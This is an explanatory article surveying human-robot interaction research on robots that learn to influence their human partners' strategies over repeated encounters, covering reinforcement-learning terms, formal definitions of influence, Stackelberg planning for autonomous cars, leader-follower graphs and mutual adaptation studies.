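# Robots that learn to influence their human partners' strategies

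## Repeated interaction with a partner who changes

In human-robot interaction, most research on how a robot's actions affect a person deals with a single encounter, such as one handover of a cup or one merge on a highway. A smaller line of work, most of it from 2020 or later, studies repeated encounters between the same person and the same robot. People remember what the robot did last time and change how they act in response. A robot that learns how those changes come about can choose its current actions to affect how the person will act in later encounters, which researchers call influence.

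*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a daily commute. An autonomous car and a human driver have similar routes and meet every day. The car is meant to slow the drivers around it when there is heavy traffic or construction ahead. On the first day the driver is cautious and slows when the car does, but sees no reason for it. So on the second day the driver goes around the car without hesitating, and what the car had learned about this person no longer holds. If the car wins back some trust, the driver may return to following it.

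Nobody tested the commute example in an experiment, but there is some evidence that people behave this way. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Mun and colleagues, 2022), people shared a simulated road with a car that tried to slow them down. Drivers yielded at first, but by the end they had learned to get past it.

### Treating the driver as fixed

The traditional design for an autonomous car treats human-driven vehicles as moving obstacles. The car predicts where each vehicle will go and plans a path that stays out of the way (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*). This is physically safe, but such cars may never get to merge on a highway, or may get stuck at a four-way stop (Dragan, 2017, *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*). The design doesn't account for how people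 react to the car, such as when a driver brakes because a car starts to merge in front.

The commuting car already goes a step further, since it has learned that its braking makes the driver brake, but it wrongly treats that response as fixed. Sagheb and colleagues call this kind of model static because it assumes that a person always responds to the same robot action in the same way. They argue that earlier algorithms for influencing people often relied on static models.

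### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using a numerical score. Its basic terms help identify exactly where the commuting car goes wrong.

The *state* is the situation at one moment, which here means the position and heading of both cars. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. After each action, the world moves to a new state and the robot receives a *reward*, a number the designer has defined to be higher for better outcomes. For the commuting car, the reward might rise as the human driver slows near a construction zone and drop sharply in a collision. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, and learning means adjusting the policy over many tries to increase the total reward. In the standard formal setting, the Markov decision process, the next state and the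 reward depend only on the present state, the action and chance.

When the robot meets the same person over and over, the total needs one more ingredient. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that sets how much later reward counts. If R₀ is the reward from today's meeting, R₁ the reward from tomorrow's and so on, the robot maximises

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + γ³R₃ + …

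An example with invented numbers shows how γ affects the robot's choice. Suppose braking hard slows the driver a lot today, which earns 10 points, but makes the driver avoid the car on every later day, which earns 0. Slowing gently earns 6 points today and keeps the driver behind the car, so it earns 6 again each day. The total discounted reward is 10 for hard braking and 6/(1 − γ) for gentle slowing. Gentle slowing earns more whenever γ is above 0.4, and at γ = 0.9 it earns 60. A *greedy* robot, which maximises reward in the current meeting and ignores later ones (γ = 0), brakes hard.

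A high discount factor makes the car give more weight to future rewards, but the car still has to learn from experience that braking hard today leads to avoidance tomorrow. Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to learning this.

### Non-stationary partners and hidden state

Wang, Shih and colleagues (2021) explain in *Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* why a partner who changes makes learning harder for a robot. The robot controls only its own policy and treats everything else as its environment, including the other person, whose habits help determine which state follows an action and how much reward it brings. This works as long as those habits stay the same, but when they change, the rules of the environment change too. For example, braking with a driver close behind might slow both cars on Monday, while on Tuesday the same action in the same state leads the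 driver to overtake, leaving the lane behind empty. A partner whose policy changes over time is *non-stationary*, and so is the robot's learning problem. If the robot learns from both days' data together, it ends up with a policy that may suit neither day.

In a small driving simulation, Xie and colleagues measured how much a learner loses by not modelling its partner. A learning car has to pass another car, which follows a fixed program and always moves into the lane that the learner chose last time. A collision loses the learner one point, and nothing else affects the score. A learner that kept track of its own last lane could pass safely every time. Soft actor-critic, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm with no model of the partner, ended up choosing its lane more or less at random, which gets a car past at best about half the time. Another algorithm in the comparison kept choosing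 the same lane and failing to pass. A version of Xie and colleagues' own method, which used the previous meeting to predict the partner, came close to the best possible result. Because the other car followed its rule exactly, which human drivers would not do, the experiment is good evidence of what a learner loses without a partner model but weak evidence of how well such a model would predict people.

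The learner without a model failed because it could not observe its partner's strategy. Wang and colleagues note that if the robot could observe the strategy exactly, it would face an ordinary Markov decision process. The commuting car can sense the driver's speed and steering, but not the intention behind them. This condition is called *partial observability*, and the part that the robot cannot observe is the *hidden state*.

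Work on repeated interaction gives the hidden part a particular structure. The learning agent under the designer's control is the *ego agent*, and the other agent is the *partner*, whether the two cooperate or compete. They meet in a series of *interactions*, each one a round of play. During interaction i the partner follows a *latent strategy* zᵢ, a compact hidden description of how the partner behaves, such as "follow the car" or "avoid it". The strategy stays the same during the round and can change before the next one. Xie and colleagues write the change as

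zᵢ₊₁ ~ f( · | zᵢ, τᵢ)

where τᵢ is the record of states, actions and rewards from round i. In words: tomorrow's strategy depends, with some randomness, on today's strategy and on what happened today. The rule f is the partner's *latent dynamics*, and the robot never observes it directly.

These assumptions simplify real behavior. A driver can change their mind halfway through an encounter, and a day-to-day rule can describe trust that takes a week to rebuild only if z includes that week's history. But the assumptions make the learning problem much smaller, with one unknown to estimate per round.

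The rule f can also change. Someone who follows the car after a smooth day and avoids it after a jerky one changes strategy often but keeps the same rule. If after a month the same person passes the car whatever it did the day before, they have adopted a new rule. This is *long-term adaptation*, and it is a harder problem than a change of strategy because the robot's record of past responses reflects a rule the person no longer follows. *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022) treats one person who goes through three rules and three people who each follow a different rule as the same problem, since the robot faces three different latent dynamics in both cases.

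### Predicting, adapting and influencing

A robot with a changing partner can predict the partner, adapt to the partner, or act so that the partner changes.

Predicting means estimating what the partner will do next time. The commuting car braked for no visible reason yesterday, so it predicts that the driver will pass today. This prediction doesn't affect what happens on the road unless the car acts on it.

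A robot adapts by choosing the action that suits its partner's strategy, taking that strategy as given. In Xie and colleagues' version of the commute, if the driver behind the robot car is likely to pass as soon as it slows by much, the car should slow gradually to keep the driver behind it for as long as possible. If the driver will slow down too, the car can brake at once.

A robot can adapt to its partner without prediction. Wang and colleagues describe a family of methods that forget old experience and train on recent data. Such a robot adapts late. If a driver's behaviour changes every day, the robot is prepared for the previous day's behaviour. Late adaptation can still help a good deal. Dragan reports an online study in which 234 people worked with a robot avatar on collaborative travelling-salesman puzzles, where the aim is to visit a set of points in the least time. One robot computed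 the best joint plan at the start and kept to its share of it. Another recomputed the plan each time the person reached a target, and teams with this robot finished significantly faster. People also preferred it, especially in the beginning. A third robot predicted which target the person was heading for and could replan before the person arrived. All the adaptation took place within single puzzles, where the person's habits had little time to change.

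A robot influences its partner when it chooses an action because of its effect on the partner's later strategy. As a working definition, influence is robot behaviour that changes the partner's behaviour in a way that raises the robot's reward. The commuting car, for example, drives to earn the driver's trust, even when doing so brings no reward in itself. Once the driver is used to following, the car slows gradually near the construction zone, and the driver slows behind it.

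An adapting robot also affects people. A car that slows gently because this suits the driver today may well make that driver more willing to follow tomorrow. Unlike an adapting robot, an influencing robot considers how its actions today will affect its partner's strategy tomorrow.

Influencing a partner helps only if the robot would do better against some of the partner's strategies than others. In the lane-passing simulation, all of the partner's strategies were equally good for the robot, and Xie and colleagues report that a robot that took its effect on the partner into account did no better than one that ignored it. Learning to influence a partner is also harder. Wang and colleagues point out that even estimating a partner's current strategy is difficult with limited data, before the robot learns how the partner moves from one strategy to another, and that the robot may have to find good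 responses to many strategies.

### From planned to learned influence

Robots that exploit their effect on people came before robots that learn how to do so. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) fixed the form of the human model in advance, as a driver who plans optimally for a reward function inferred from human behaviour. Planning with this model, the car merged in front of people to slow them, and a user study suggested that real drivers responded as intended. Xie and colleagues' algorithm LILI (2020) used no model of the person's reward and instead learned latent strategies from the robot's own experience. Wang and colleagues' SILI (2021) added a reward for keeping the partner's strategy stable. The partners in both projects were simulated agents or robots, except for one human expert who played air hockey against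 a version of LILI that did not try to influence its opponent. Parekh, Habibian and Losey (2022) followed with a user study of learned influence in *RILI*, in which 18 people built towers from blocks that a robot arm pushed towards them. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead used recorded interactions between people as the source of experience. The simulated-road study of 2022 had raised doubts about how long influence lasts. In response, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) introduced a method that also models the person's long-term adaptation, in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*.

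Robots can learn to influence people without being explicitly programmed or rewarded for it. Sadigh and colleagues did not program the merging manoeuvre; it came out of the optimisation. Xie and colleagues likewise stress that their method contains no special reward for influence. The robot learns how its behaviour relates to the partner's next strategy, maximises reward over many interactions, and starts to steer the partner. If this holds widely, designers could build robots that steer people without intending to.

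Several things constrain a robot's influence on its partner. People adapt to the robot, and they differ in how they respond to it. Learned policies can also be fragile. Xie and colleagues had planned to test LILI against human opponents but found its policy too brittle. Designers can also limit what a robot may do to change the person it works with.

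## What counts as influence

The working definition of influence contains two causal claims: the robot changes its partner's behaviour, and that change raises the robot's reward. Sagheb and colleagues (2025) formally defined a similar idea, but their definition leaves out both claims.

Call the robot's initial policy π⁰ and the person's baseline policy h⁰. A new robot policy π′ is influential if it meets two conditions:

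- **Reward condition:** π′ has a higher expected cumulative reward than π⁰.
- **Change condition:** the person follows a policy different from h⁰ when interacting with π′.

The paper's example is an autonomous car that earns reward for keeping a human driver at a safe speed. Its initial policy is to stay in the right lane while the person speeds along the left. If the car merges into the left lane instead, the person switches from aggressive to defensive driving and the car's reward goes up, so both conditions hold.

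A policy is influential only relative to a baseline. Almost any policy earns more reward than one that crashes, so a claim of influence means little until the baseline is known. The abstract also describes influence as intentional change, but neither condition refers to how the robot arrived at its policy. A car that learned the merge by trial and error meets both conditions as well as one that planned it from a model of the driver.

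### Interdependence

Sagheb and colleagues apply the definition only where the two agents are interdependent. Both agents' actions have to affect the state of the world, and each agent's reward has to depend on the whole state, including the part the other controls. A collision penalty meets the condition on rewards because a collision depends on where both cars are. The agents may cooperate, compete or do both, and neither knows exactly what the other is trying to achieve.

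The paper also explains in words that the robot's performance must depend on what the person does, and the person must be willing to change in response to the robot. A driver asleep in a car that blocks the road greatly affects the robot's reward but won't respond to the robot. A pedestrian who steps back from a passing delivery robot does respond, but the robot gains nothing if it would have driven the same route at the same speed otherwise.

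Influence seems to depend more on how the partner responds than on the partner's reward. In some of Sagheb and colleagues' simulations, the partner picks its next move by programmed rules and has no reward to maximise, but the robot could still influence it, for example by trapping an evading partner at the top of a circle. Interdependence also doesn't guarantee a gain from influence. In Xie and colleagues' lane-passing simulation, influencing the other car earned the learner nothing extra.

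### One policy, two kinds of behaviour

The driver follows the car after a smooth day and avoids it after a jerky one, so they will follow a smooth car every day and keep avoiding a jerky one. Sagheb and colleagues define a person's policy as a function of the whole history of states and actions, so the same policy produces both behaviors and never changes. Taken literally, this definition means that the change condition fails and neither car has influenced the driver.

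Long-term adaptation raises the same problem. If a driver adopts a new rule after a month, a single policy with a condition about the first month can describe the driver's behaviour both before and after the change. If a policy can depend on everything that has happened so far, we can write any change in behaviour into it afterwards, so no change in behaviour would count as a change of policy.

Comparing behaviour works better. The change condition then requires that the person acts differently with π′ than with π⁰. This is broad enough to include a driver who brakes once because a car has cut in. Researchers who study single encounters do call that influence, but for repeated interaction a stricter test is to compare what the driver does in the same traffic situation after a week with each car. If the driver does the same thing both times, the two cars produced momentary reactions at most.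 If the driver follows after one week and passes after the other, the driver has come away with different latent strategies. Elsewhere in the paper, Sagheb and colleagues describe influence as altering the human's strategy, which fits this test better than their formal condition does.

### Gains that the person did not bring about

Suppose the commuting car starts to accelerate more gently, which increases its reward by saving energy. The driver behind then starts leaving a longer gap, which doesn't affect the car's reward. Both conditions hold, because the car's reward has increased and the driver's behavior has changed, even though the driver's change didn't contribute to the increase.

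To separate the two effects, let J(π, b) be the robot's expected cumulative reward when it follows policy π and the person behaves in the way b. Let b⁰ be how the person would behave with the baseline robot, and b′ how they behave with the new one. The total gain then splits into two parts:

J(π′, b′) − J(π⁰, b⁰) = [J(π′, b⁰) − J(π⁰, b⁰)] + [J(π′, b′) − J(π′, b⁰)]

The left bracket is the *direct gain*, which the robot would get if the person carried on as before. The right bracket is the *gain through the person*. A repaired definition would require both the gain through the person and the total gain to be positive.

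In an example with invented numbers, the energy-saving car and a merging car both start with 5 points. The energy-saving car rises to 8 whatever the driver does, so its gain through the person is 0. The merging car would drop to 1 if the driver didn't slow down, because a collision would be likely, but the driver does slow down and it rises to 9. Its direct gain is −4 and its gain through the person is 8, so merging is worthwhile only because the driver reacts.

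The person may also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as a speed camera installed that week. So b⁰ has to describe what the person would do with the baseline robot over the same period, rather than what they did before the new robot arrived. Nobody can observe both b⁰ and b′ in one person, because a driver who has spent a week with one car is no longer new to the other. Experimenters can only rule out particular other explanations for a change. Before one of their driving studies, Sagheb and colleagues had people practise without autonomous cars until they consistently reached expert-level scores, so that improving skill would not be mistaken for a response to the robot.

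### Keeping a partner from changing

A robot can also gain by preventing a change. Suppose the driver is about to lose patience with the commuting car, but the car drives so predictably that the driver keeps following it. The driver has not changed since the first day, so the original change condition fails. But the driver would be passing the baseline car by now, so a comparison with that car over the same period detects the influence. Wang and colleagues' SILI aims at this kind of influence by rewarding stability.

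A record of steady behaviour therefore doesn't show whether the robot had any influence. The robot may have kept the driver's behaviour steady, or the driver might have followed the baseline car just as steadily.

### Changes that cost the robot reward

A car that always yields may teach people to drive aggressively around it. If the car earns reward for slowing other drivers down, this change lowers its reward, so the change doesn't count as influence under the reward condition. In their introduction, Sagheb and colleagues nonetheless use such a car as an example of an influential robot.

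The definition of influence includes reward because not every change in a person's behaviour is meaningful, and because the researchers wanted something a robot could optimise. But this makes influence depend on what the designers happen to reward. A car that pushes a driver into driving aggressively counts as influencing the driver if the designers wanted faster traffic, but not if they wanted slower traffic.

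Both cases matter to anyone concerned with what robots do to people. A simple fix is to use *effect* for any change the robot causes in a person's behaviour, and *influence* only for effects that raise the robot's reward. Calling a change an effect or an influence leaves open whether the robot has manipulated the person, because manipulation depends on more than the robot's reward.

Whether a behavior counts as influential can also depend on the number of interactions, because Sagheb and colleagues add up reward over the whole series. In the earlier braking example, with gentle slowing as the baseline, hard braking is influential over one day, when it earns 10 points against the baseline's 6, but not over ten days, when it earns 10 against 60.

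### Measures that leave reward out

Researchers in automated driving have other ways to measure how one vehicle affects another, and most of them don't involve reward. The researchers use models trained to predict where vehicles will go, and compare two predictions for the same driver. The methods differ in what they change about the robot between the two predictions.

One option is to tell the model what the robot is going to do. Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, compare a prediction for driver B that takes car A's plan into account with a prediction that doesn't. They measure the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a list of possible paths b is

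D = Σ p(b | a) log [p(b | a) / p(b)]

Here p(b) is the probability that B takes path b, and p(b | a) is the probability that B takes it given A's plan a. If a driver brakes with probability 0.2 in general and 0.9 when the car changes lanes in front, D is about 1.15 with natural logarithms. The score for the pair is the average of D over all the plans A might follow, known as mutual information. Tolstaya and colleagues trained their model on 19 million driving scenes. Giving the model A's actual future path improved its predictions for B by about 10%.

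D is useful mainly because a planner can compute it for each manoeuvre before choosing one. The averaged score, mutual information, is less informative because it is the same whether A affects B or B affects A. It is also zero if the robot always does the same thing. If a car merges every time and the driver yields every time, learning that the car will merge doesn't improve the prediction of what the driver will do. Two cars that brake for the same obstacle can also score high without affecting each other, unless the model includes information about the obstacle.

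Imagining the scene without the robot does reveal the influence of the car that always merges. *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic* (2019) predicts what a driver would do if the robot car were absent and attributes the whole difference in behavior to the robot. The paper acknowledges that a real driver may be braking for someone three cars ahead, but treats a single cause as a useful approximation. Sagheb and colleagues also cite *Interpretable Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles via Counterfactual Responsibility* (2023) for this approach, but that paper uses counterfactuals to estimate how much an agent takes other agents' welfare into account.

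Removal captures the effect of the robot's mere presence, such as people slowing down near any automated car regardless of what it does. It therefore doesn't show which of the robot's actions made the difference, and even a robot that had broken down in the middle of the road would get a high score.

A broader method measures how far people would depart from their nominal behaviour, the motion they intended. In *Surprise Potential as a Measure of Interactivity in Driving Scenarios*, Ding, Veer and colleagues (2025) edit a recorded scene so that one vehicle behaves differently, for instance by keeping a constant speed or making a lane change taken from another recording. They then predict everyone's movements again and measure how much the predictions change. Their method includes both removal and conditional prediction, since two of the edits they tried were deleting the vehicle and supplying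 its actual future path.

With hypothetical edits, the score includes influence that a vehicle could have but never exerts. A driver close behind a lorry would have to brake hard if the lorry did, so the pair can score high even if the lorry never brakes hard during the trip. A high score therefore doesn't show that anyone changed their behaviour.

Ding and colleagues' preferred version measures the shift with the Wasserstein distance, which, unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, takes into account how far the predicted paths move on the road. They had people judge which of two scenes was more interactive and trained a model on the answers. The new score had a correlation of more than 0.82 with that model, so it matches human intuition about interactivity fairly well, though that intuition may not track influence.

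These measures ignore the robot's reward, so they count effects that lower it, which Sagheb and colleagues' definition excludes. But they are poorly suited to repeated interaction. Tolstaya and colleagues' model uses 2 seconds of history to predict 15 seconds ahead. Deleting the robot from this morning's scene doesn't remove the driver's experience of it from last week. To detect a change in the driver's strategy, a researcher would have to delete the robot from the earlier days as well, or compare how the driver acts in the same situation after different histories.

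### Influence by design

So far the robot has affected people through its choice of actions. Sagheb and colleagues call this *influence by action* and distinguish it from *influence by design*, in which features such as a robot's appearance, posture or apparent gender alter people's willingness to work with it. Gaze, gestures and tone of voice are borderline cases because a robot performs them. They can sensibly be classified by how they were chosen. Nodding is part of the design if the designers decide that a robot always nods while listening, but it is influence by action if the robot learned to nod because doing so makes this person more likely to cooperate tomorrow.

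*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2026) varied the expressiveness of Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot, while people made decisions with it. According to Drexel University's press release, *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty healthy men each spent about two and a half hours with the robot. Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded with half of them, and stayed motionless with the rest.

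Each man had two interactions with the robot Pepper without errors, then a third in which it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons. Every interaction began with four minutes of small talk, followed by two tasks. In one, the participant chose the most useful of three items for surviving on a desert island, and Pepper argued for an item he had not chosen. In the other, he ranked five paintings, listened to Pepper's critique and could revise the ranking. The researchers recorded how often participants changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion.

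Pepper's influence score fell from 0.25 in the reliable interactions to 0.10 after the errors, according to *Pepper robot trust study finds social gestures can backfire*, a second-hand summary on the trade site humanoid.guide. The university also reports a drop of more than half. The errors always came last in these sessions, so part of the drop may be due to participants growing tired of the tasks.

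Expressiveness itself had a less clear effect on decisions. In a popular account of the study, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), four of the researchers report that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. The difference was mainly in how people processed the errors. With the expressive Pepper, mistakes came with more activity in brain regions involved in reasoning about other people, and participants who trusted the robot less also followed its advice less. With the motionless Pepper, trust did not predict participants' decisions. The analyses linking brain activity, hormones, trust and decisions were exploratory, so the effect of what Pepper said and did is larger and better supported than the effect of its expressiveness.

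The study can't show how people respond to a robot that learns to influence them. A hidden operator controlled Pepper from a script (the Wizard of Oz method), so the robot learned nothing about its partners and did not choose its gestures for their effect. It also had no reward to maximise, so the reward condition doesn't apply. Researchers can work without an operator, as Heron and Lau (2026) did in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, a pilot study with an autonomous social robot. The Pepper study also tested young men from a Western population, with one model of robot that made errors in conversation, so its results may not apply to a robot arm that drops a part or a car that brakes too late.

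## Leading and following

When a robot changes what a person does, researchers often say that the robot leads and the person follows, but they mean quite different things by these words. In game theory, a leader is the player who commits to an action before the other responds. In a team, the leader is whoever the others follow, and a robot can try to take over that role. In studies of two partners sharing a task, leading can mean holding to a strategy until the partner adopts it, which works only if the partner is willing to switch. Each meaning comes with its own model of the person, which requires different knowledge about people before the robot interacts with anyone.

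### Committing first

In a *Stackelberg game*, the leader commits to an action and the follower then chooses the best response. A leader who can predict that response can pick the action whose response suits it best. Sadigh and colleagues applied this idea to driving in 2016, with the autonomous car as leader. On a real road both drivers act at once, but the car plans as if its own next few seconds of driving were settled and the person would react to them.

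Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, explains why the car doesn't solve the full game, in which each driver reasons about the other. The computation is prohibitive even with a small set of discrete actions, and steering and acceleration are continuous. The full game may also have several equilibria, with no clear way to choose between them. And people don't solve games in everyday tasks "when they are not playing chess". In the simpler Stackelberg version, the driver only has to take the car's plan as given and choose the best response.

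Let x be the current positions and speeds, u_R the robot's planned actions over a short horizon, and u_H the person's. If R_H is the person's total reward over that horizon and R_R the robot's, the planner solves two problems, one inside the other:

u_H\*(x, u_R) = arg max over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R\* = arg max over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H\*(x, u_R))

The first line gives the person's best response to a given plan. The second gives the plan the robot car chooses when it treats that response as a consequence of the plan. The car carries out only the first step and then plans again.

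A toy example shows the effect of the nesting. Suppose a car can move a fraction m of the way into the next lane, where a driver is choosing a speed v in metres per second. The driver likes to travel at 30 but finds speed riskier the further the car intrudes, so R_H = −(v − 30)² − 20mv. The driver's best response is v = 30 − 10m. The car's reward, R_R = −v² − 400m², is higher when the driver is slower and lower when the car intrudes further. If the car treated the driver's speed as fixed, moving over would only reduce its reward, so it would stay in its lane. If it accounts for the driver's response, its best choice is m = 0.6, which slows the driver to 24.

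The car's reward rises from −900 to −720. Under the earlier definition of influence, the direct gain is −144 and the gain through the person is 324.

In this example a formula gives the driver's response, but with realistic rewards there is none, and the response is itself the result of an optimisation. To improve its plan, the car needs to know how a small change in its actions would alter that result. Sadigh uses the fact that at the person's best response the slope of R_H with respect to u_H is zero. Differentiating this condition gives

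∂u_H\*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ · ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R

For the toy driver the two second derivatives are −2 and −20, so the slope is −10, which means that moving over by another tenth of a lane lowers the driver's speed by 1 metre per second. The planner feeds this slope into a standard numerical optimiser and can compute a plan in close to real time.

All of this requires R_H. To learn it, Sadigh and colleagues recorded one person driving in a simulator and used inverse reinforcement learning to find a reward function that makes the recorded behaviour close to optimal. The function was a weighted sum of a few features, such as keeping to the middle of the lane, driving near the speed limit and avoiding collisions.

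Ten people with at least two years' driving experience then drove in a two-dimensional simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. They met a control car, which was rewarded for driving fast and avoiding collisions, and a car that was also rewarded for affecting the person's driving in a particular way. In one scenario, the extra reward term penalised the square of the person's speed. The car pulled in front of people from the next lane, and they drove significantly slower than with the control car (p < 0.0001). In another, the car started ahead of the person in the same lane and was rewarded when the person moved to one side. It blocked two lanes, and people moved into the third. At an intersection, the car backed up slightly, and significantly more people went first.

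This is decent evidence that a rough model of one driver is enough to move other drivers in a chosen direction, at least in a simple simulator. Sadigh notes that real drivers didn't match the model exactly. The experiment is weaker evidence for influence the designers didn't ask for, because they wrote the effect on the person into the reward. Sadigh also tried a car whose only task was to reach its destination quickly, this time with a simulated driver, and merging in front of the driver also served that goal.

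The driver in the model never tries to influence the car. The model therefore doesn't describe someone who speeds up to keep the car from merging, and Sadigh acknowledges that it would not work well with adversaries. It also fails with a driver who is looking at a phone. Sadigh therefore extended the method so that the car estimates the probability of each of several driver types and earns extra reward for reducing its uncertainty. The car might edge towards the next lane to see whether the driver reacts. In simulation and in a user study, the car identified attentive and distracted drivers more accurately this way than by passive observation.

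The planner relies on what Sagheb and colleagues call a static model. It does not update this model from earlier encounters, and its influence fades over many rounds as people adapt.

### Who follows whom in a team

In a group, a robot can also gain influence by changing who follows whom. Kwon, Li and colleagues developed a method for this in *Influencing Leading and Following in Human-Robot Teams* (2019), and Li, Kwon and Sadigh published an extended version under the same title in 2021. Their example is a search and rescue team whose members can't communicate directly. A drone has found out which of two islands the team should head for, and has to draw the others there by the way it moves.

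The researchers studied a simpler version, a game in which several players move around a flat board. They capture a goal by all reaching it together, and the players have to agree on which goal without talking. Each player is either heading for a goal or following another player. The robot sees only positions and movements, so it can't directly observe which.

To infer the roles, the robot builds a *leader-follower graph*. Each player and goal is a node, and an arrow runs from each player to each possible leader. The weight w_ij on an arrow is the probability that player i is following j. A neural network estimates these weights from recent movements, one pair at a time, so the same network can handle teams of different sizes. The robot then keeps only the heaviest arrow leaving each player, or the next heaviest if the arrows would form a loop. If player 3 follows player 2 and player 2 is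 heading for the left-hand goal, the robot infers that player 3 will probably end up there too. The player with the most followers is the most influential leader.

The researchers trained the network on 186 games between pairs of people and thousands of simulated games. They told each person whom or what to follow, so the network learned what following looks like when people are instructed to do it. This may differ from how roles emerge in a group without instructions. For planning, the researchers used a version trained only on simulated three-player games. In games between three real people, it identified the right leader 63% of the time, compared with 29% for guessing.

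To use the graph, the robot considers each move it could make now, predicts what the graph would look like k steps later and chooses the move with the best predicted result. If it wants player i to follow it, it maximises the future weight w_ir, where r is the robot. To draw a team away from goal g, it picks out the most influential leader i\* and maximises

w_i\*r − w_i\*g

which is the probability that this leader follows the robot minus the probability that the leader heads for the goal. For these predictions the robot assumes that the people will keep moving at their current speed and in their current direction.

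Li and colleagues tested three kinds of influence, all with simulated players. In one test, the robot tried to get a player to follow it. The predicted probability that the player was following averaged 73%, compared with 26% for a robot that moved at random. But the prediction came from the robot's own network, and the robot chose its moves to raise that probability. It could have done so without any player actually following it.

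The other two tests measured outcomes in the game. When the robot tried to delay a team, the version that targeted the nearest player usually did better than robots without the graph. With four players and two goals, the game lasted 305 steps on average, compared with 231 for the best robot without the graph. Targeting the most influential leader was usually less effective than targeting the nearest player, and with two goals it did worse at every team size from three to six. Identifying the leader was the main reason for building the graph, so this is a weak result for the theory even though the robot caused delays.

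The differences were even smaller when the robots tried to lead a team to the best goal. With two goals, the graph-based robot that targeted the nearest player succeeded in 59 of 100 games, and a robot that went straight to the best goal and waited there succeeded in 60. With six goals, the figures were 22 and 21. Li and colleagues think the graph's advantage grows with the number of goals, but gaps of a few games in a hundred could easily be chance.

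The simulated players were also easy to lead. They were programmed to give a weight of 0.6 to their own goal and 0.4 to the centre of the crowd, so a robot that moved away from them pulled them along to some extent. The robot could also move five units per step, while they could move only one.

Li and colleagues also tested the robot with six groups of live people, in a game where each player hunts the next in a chain. The robot had to join the game, work out who was at the top of the chain and hunt that person. In the games with three people, it was in contact with its target for 231 steps on average, compared with 137 for a robot that headed for the middle of the group and 7 for one that moved at random. The graph evidently captured something about how the people were behaving. But a person running away from a robot isn't following it, so these results are little evidence about leadership.

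The researchers also ran a small demonstration in which people controlled tabletop robots from a computer while another robot tried to lead them to a goal. When five people played the hunting game, some formed alliances with players who were not next to them in the chain. A graph that adds up relationships between pairs can't represent an alliance well. Li and colleagues call for larger studies with people.

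### A partner who may or may not switch

A robot that leads a team through its movements has to assume that people will follow. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis (2017) instead has the robot estimate a person's willingness to follow.

His main example is a person and a robot called HERB carrying a table through a door. They first have to turn the table, which they can do in either direction. One direction leaves the robot facing the door, where its forward-facing sensor has a clear view, and the other leaves it facing away, which makes the task harder. A person who doesn't know about the sensor may well choose the worse direction. If the two push in opposite directions, the table doesn't move.

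Nikolaidis assumes that the person follows one strategy at a time and decides whether to change it based on the last few steps, so he calls this a *bounded-memory* model. If the robot has just shown a different strategy, the person switches to it with probability α, called the person's *adaptability*, and otherwise keeps the current one. The person never switches at α = 0 and always switches at α = 1.

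The robot doesn't know α when it meets someone, so it starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities after every response. Suppose it considers the values 0, 0.75 and 1 equally likely. It turns the table its own way for the first time, and the person keeps turning it the other way. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance that someone with that adaptability would refuse, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

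| Adaptability α | Probability before | Chance of refusing | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 1/3 | 0.25 | 1/12 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average of α falls from about 0.58 to 0.15. If the person had switched, the probabilities would have become 0, 0.43 and 0.57, and the average would have risen to 0.89. One response changes the estimate this much because the robot considers only three values of α.

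The robot then has to decide whether to insist. In Nikolaidis's formulation, it earns a reward for finishing with the table either way round, with more for the better way, and loses some reward for each step on which it and the person disagree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better way earns 10 points, the worse way earns 6, and each disagreement deducts 1. If p is the chance that the person switches, a robot that insists once more and gives in after another refusal can expect 10p + 5(1 − p) points. Giving in now earns 6, ignoring the possibility that both give way at once. Insisting is therefore better if p is above 0.2. The robot should insist before it has seen a response, when p is 0.58, and give in after one refusal, when p is 0.15.

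The robot's behavior depends as much on the rewards and penalties its designer sets as on the person's character. Nikolaidis observes that if the better way earns a far higher reward and disagreement carries almost no penalty, the robot will always insist, whoever its partner is. If the penalty for disagreement is very high, it will always give in. It treats stubborn and flexible people differently only between these extremes.

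Nikolaidis calls this arrangement *mutual adaptation* because either partner may change. He found in experiments with people that it significantly improved team performance compared with robots that only adapted to the person, both in collaboration and in tasks where a person steers a robot with a joystick. One of the alternatives was cross-training, where the person and the robot swap roles so the robot can learn what the person prefers. Cross-training doesn't model how the person might change, so the robot can't plan to cause a change.

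Nikolaidis reports that the robot could guide people towards the better strategy while retaining their trust, which a robot might be expected to lose by arguing with its partner. He measured trust by asking participants how far they agreed with the statement "HERB is trustworthy". His plot of the ratings leaves out participants whose adaptability the robot hadn't estimated with enough confidence, so it provides less evidence about people whose adaptability is hard to estimate.

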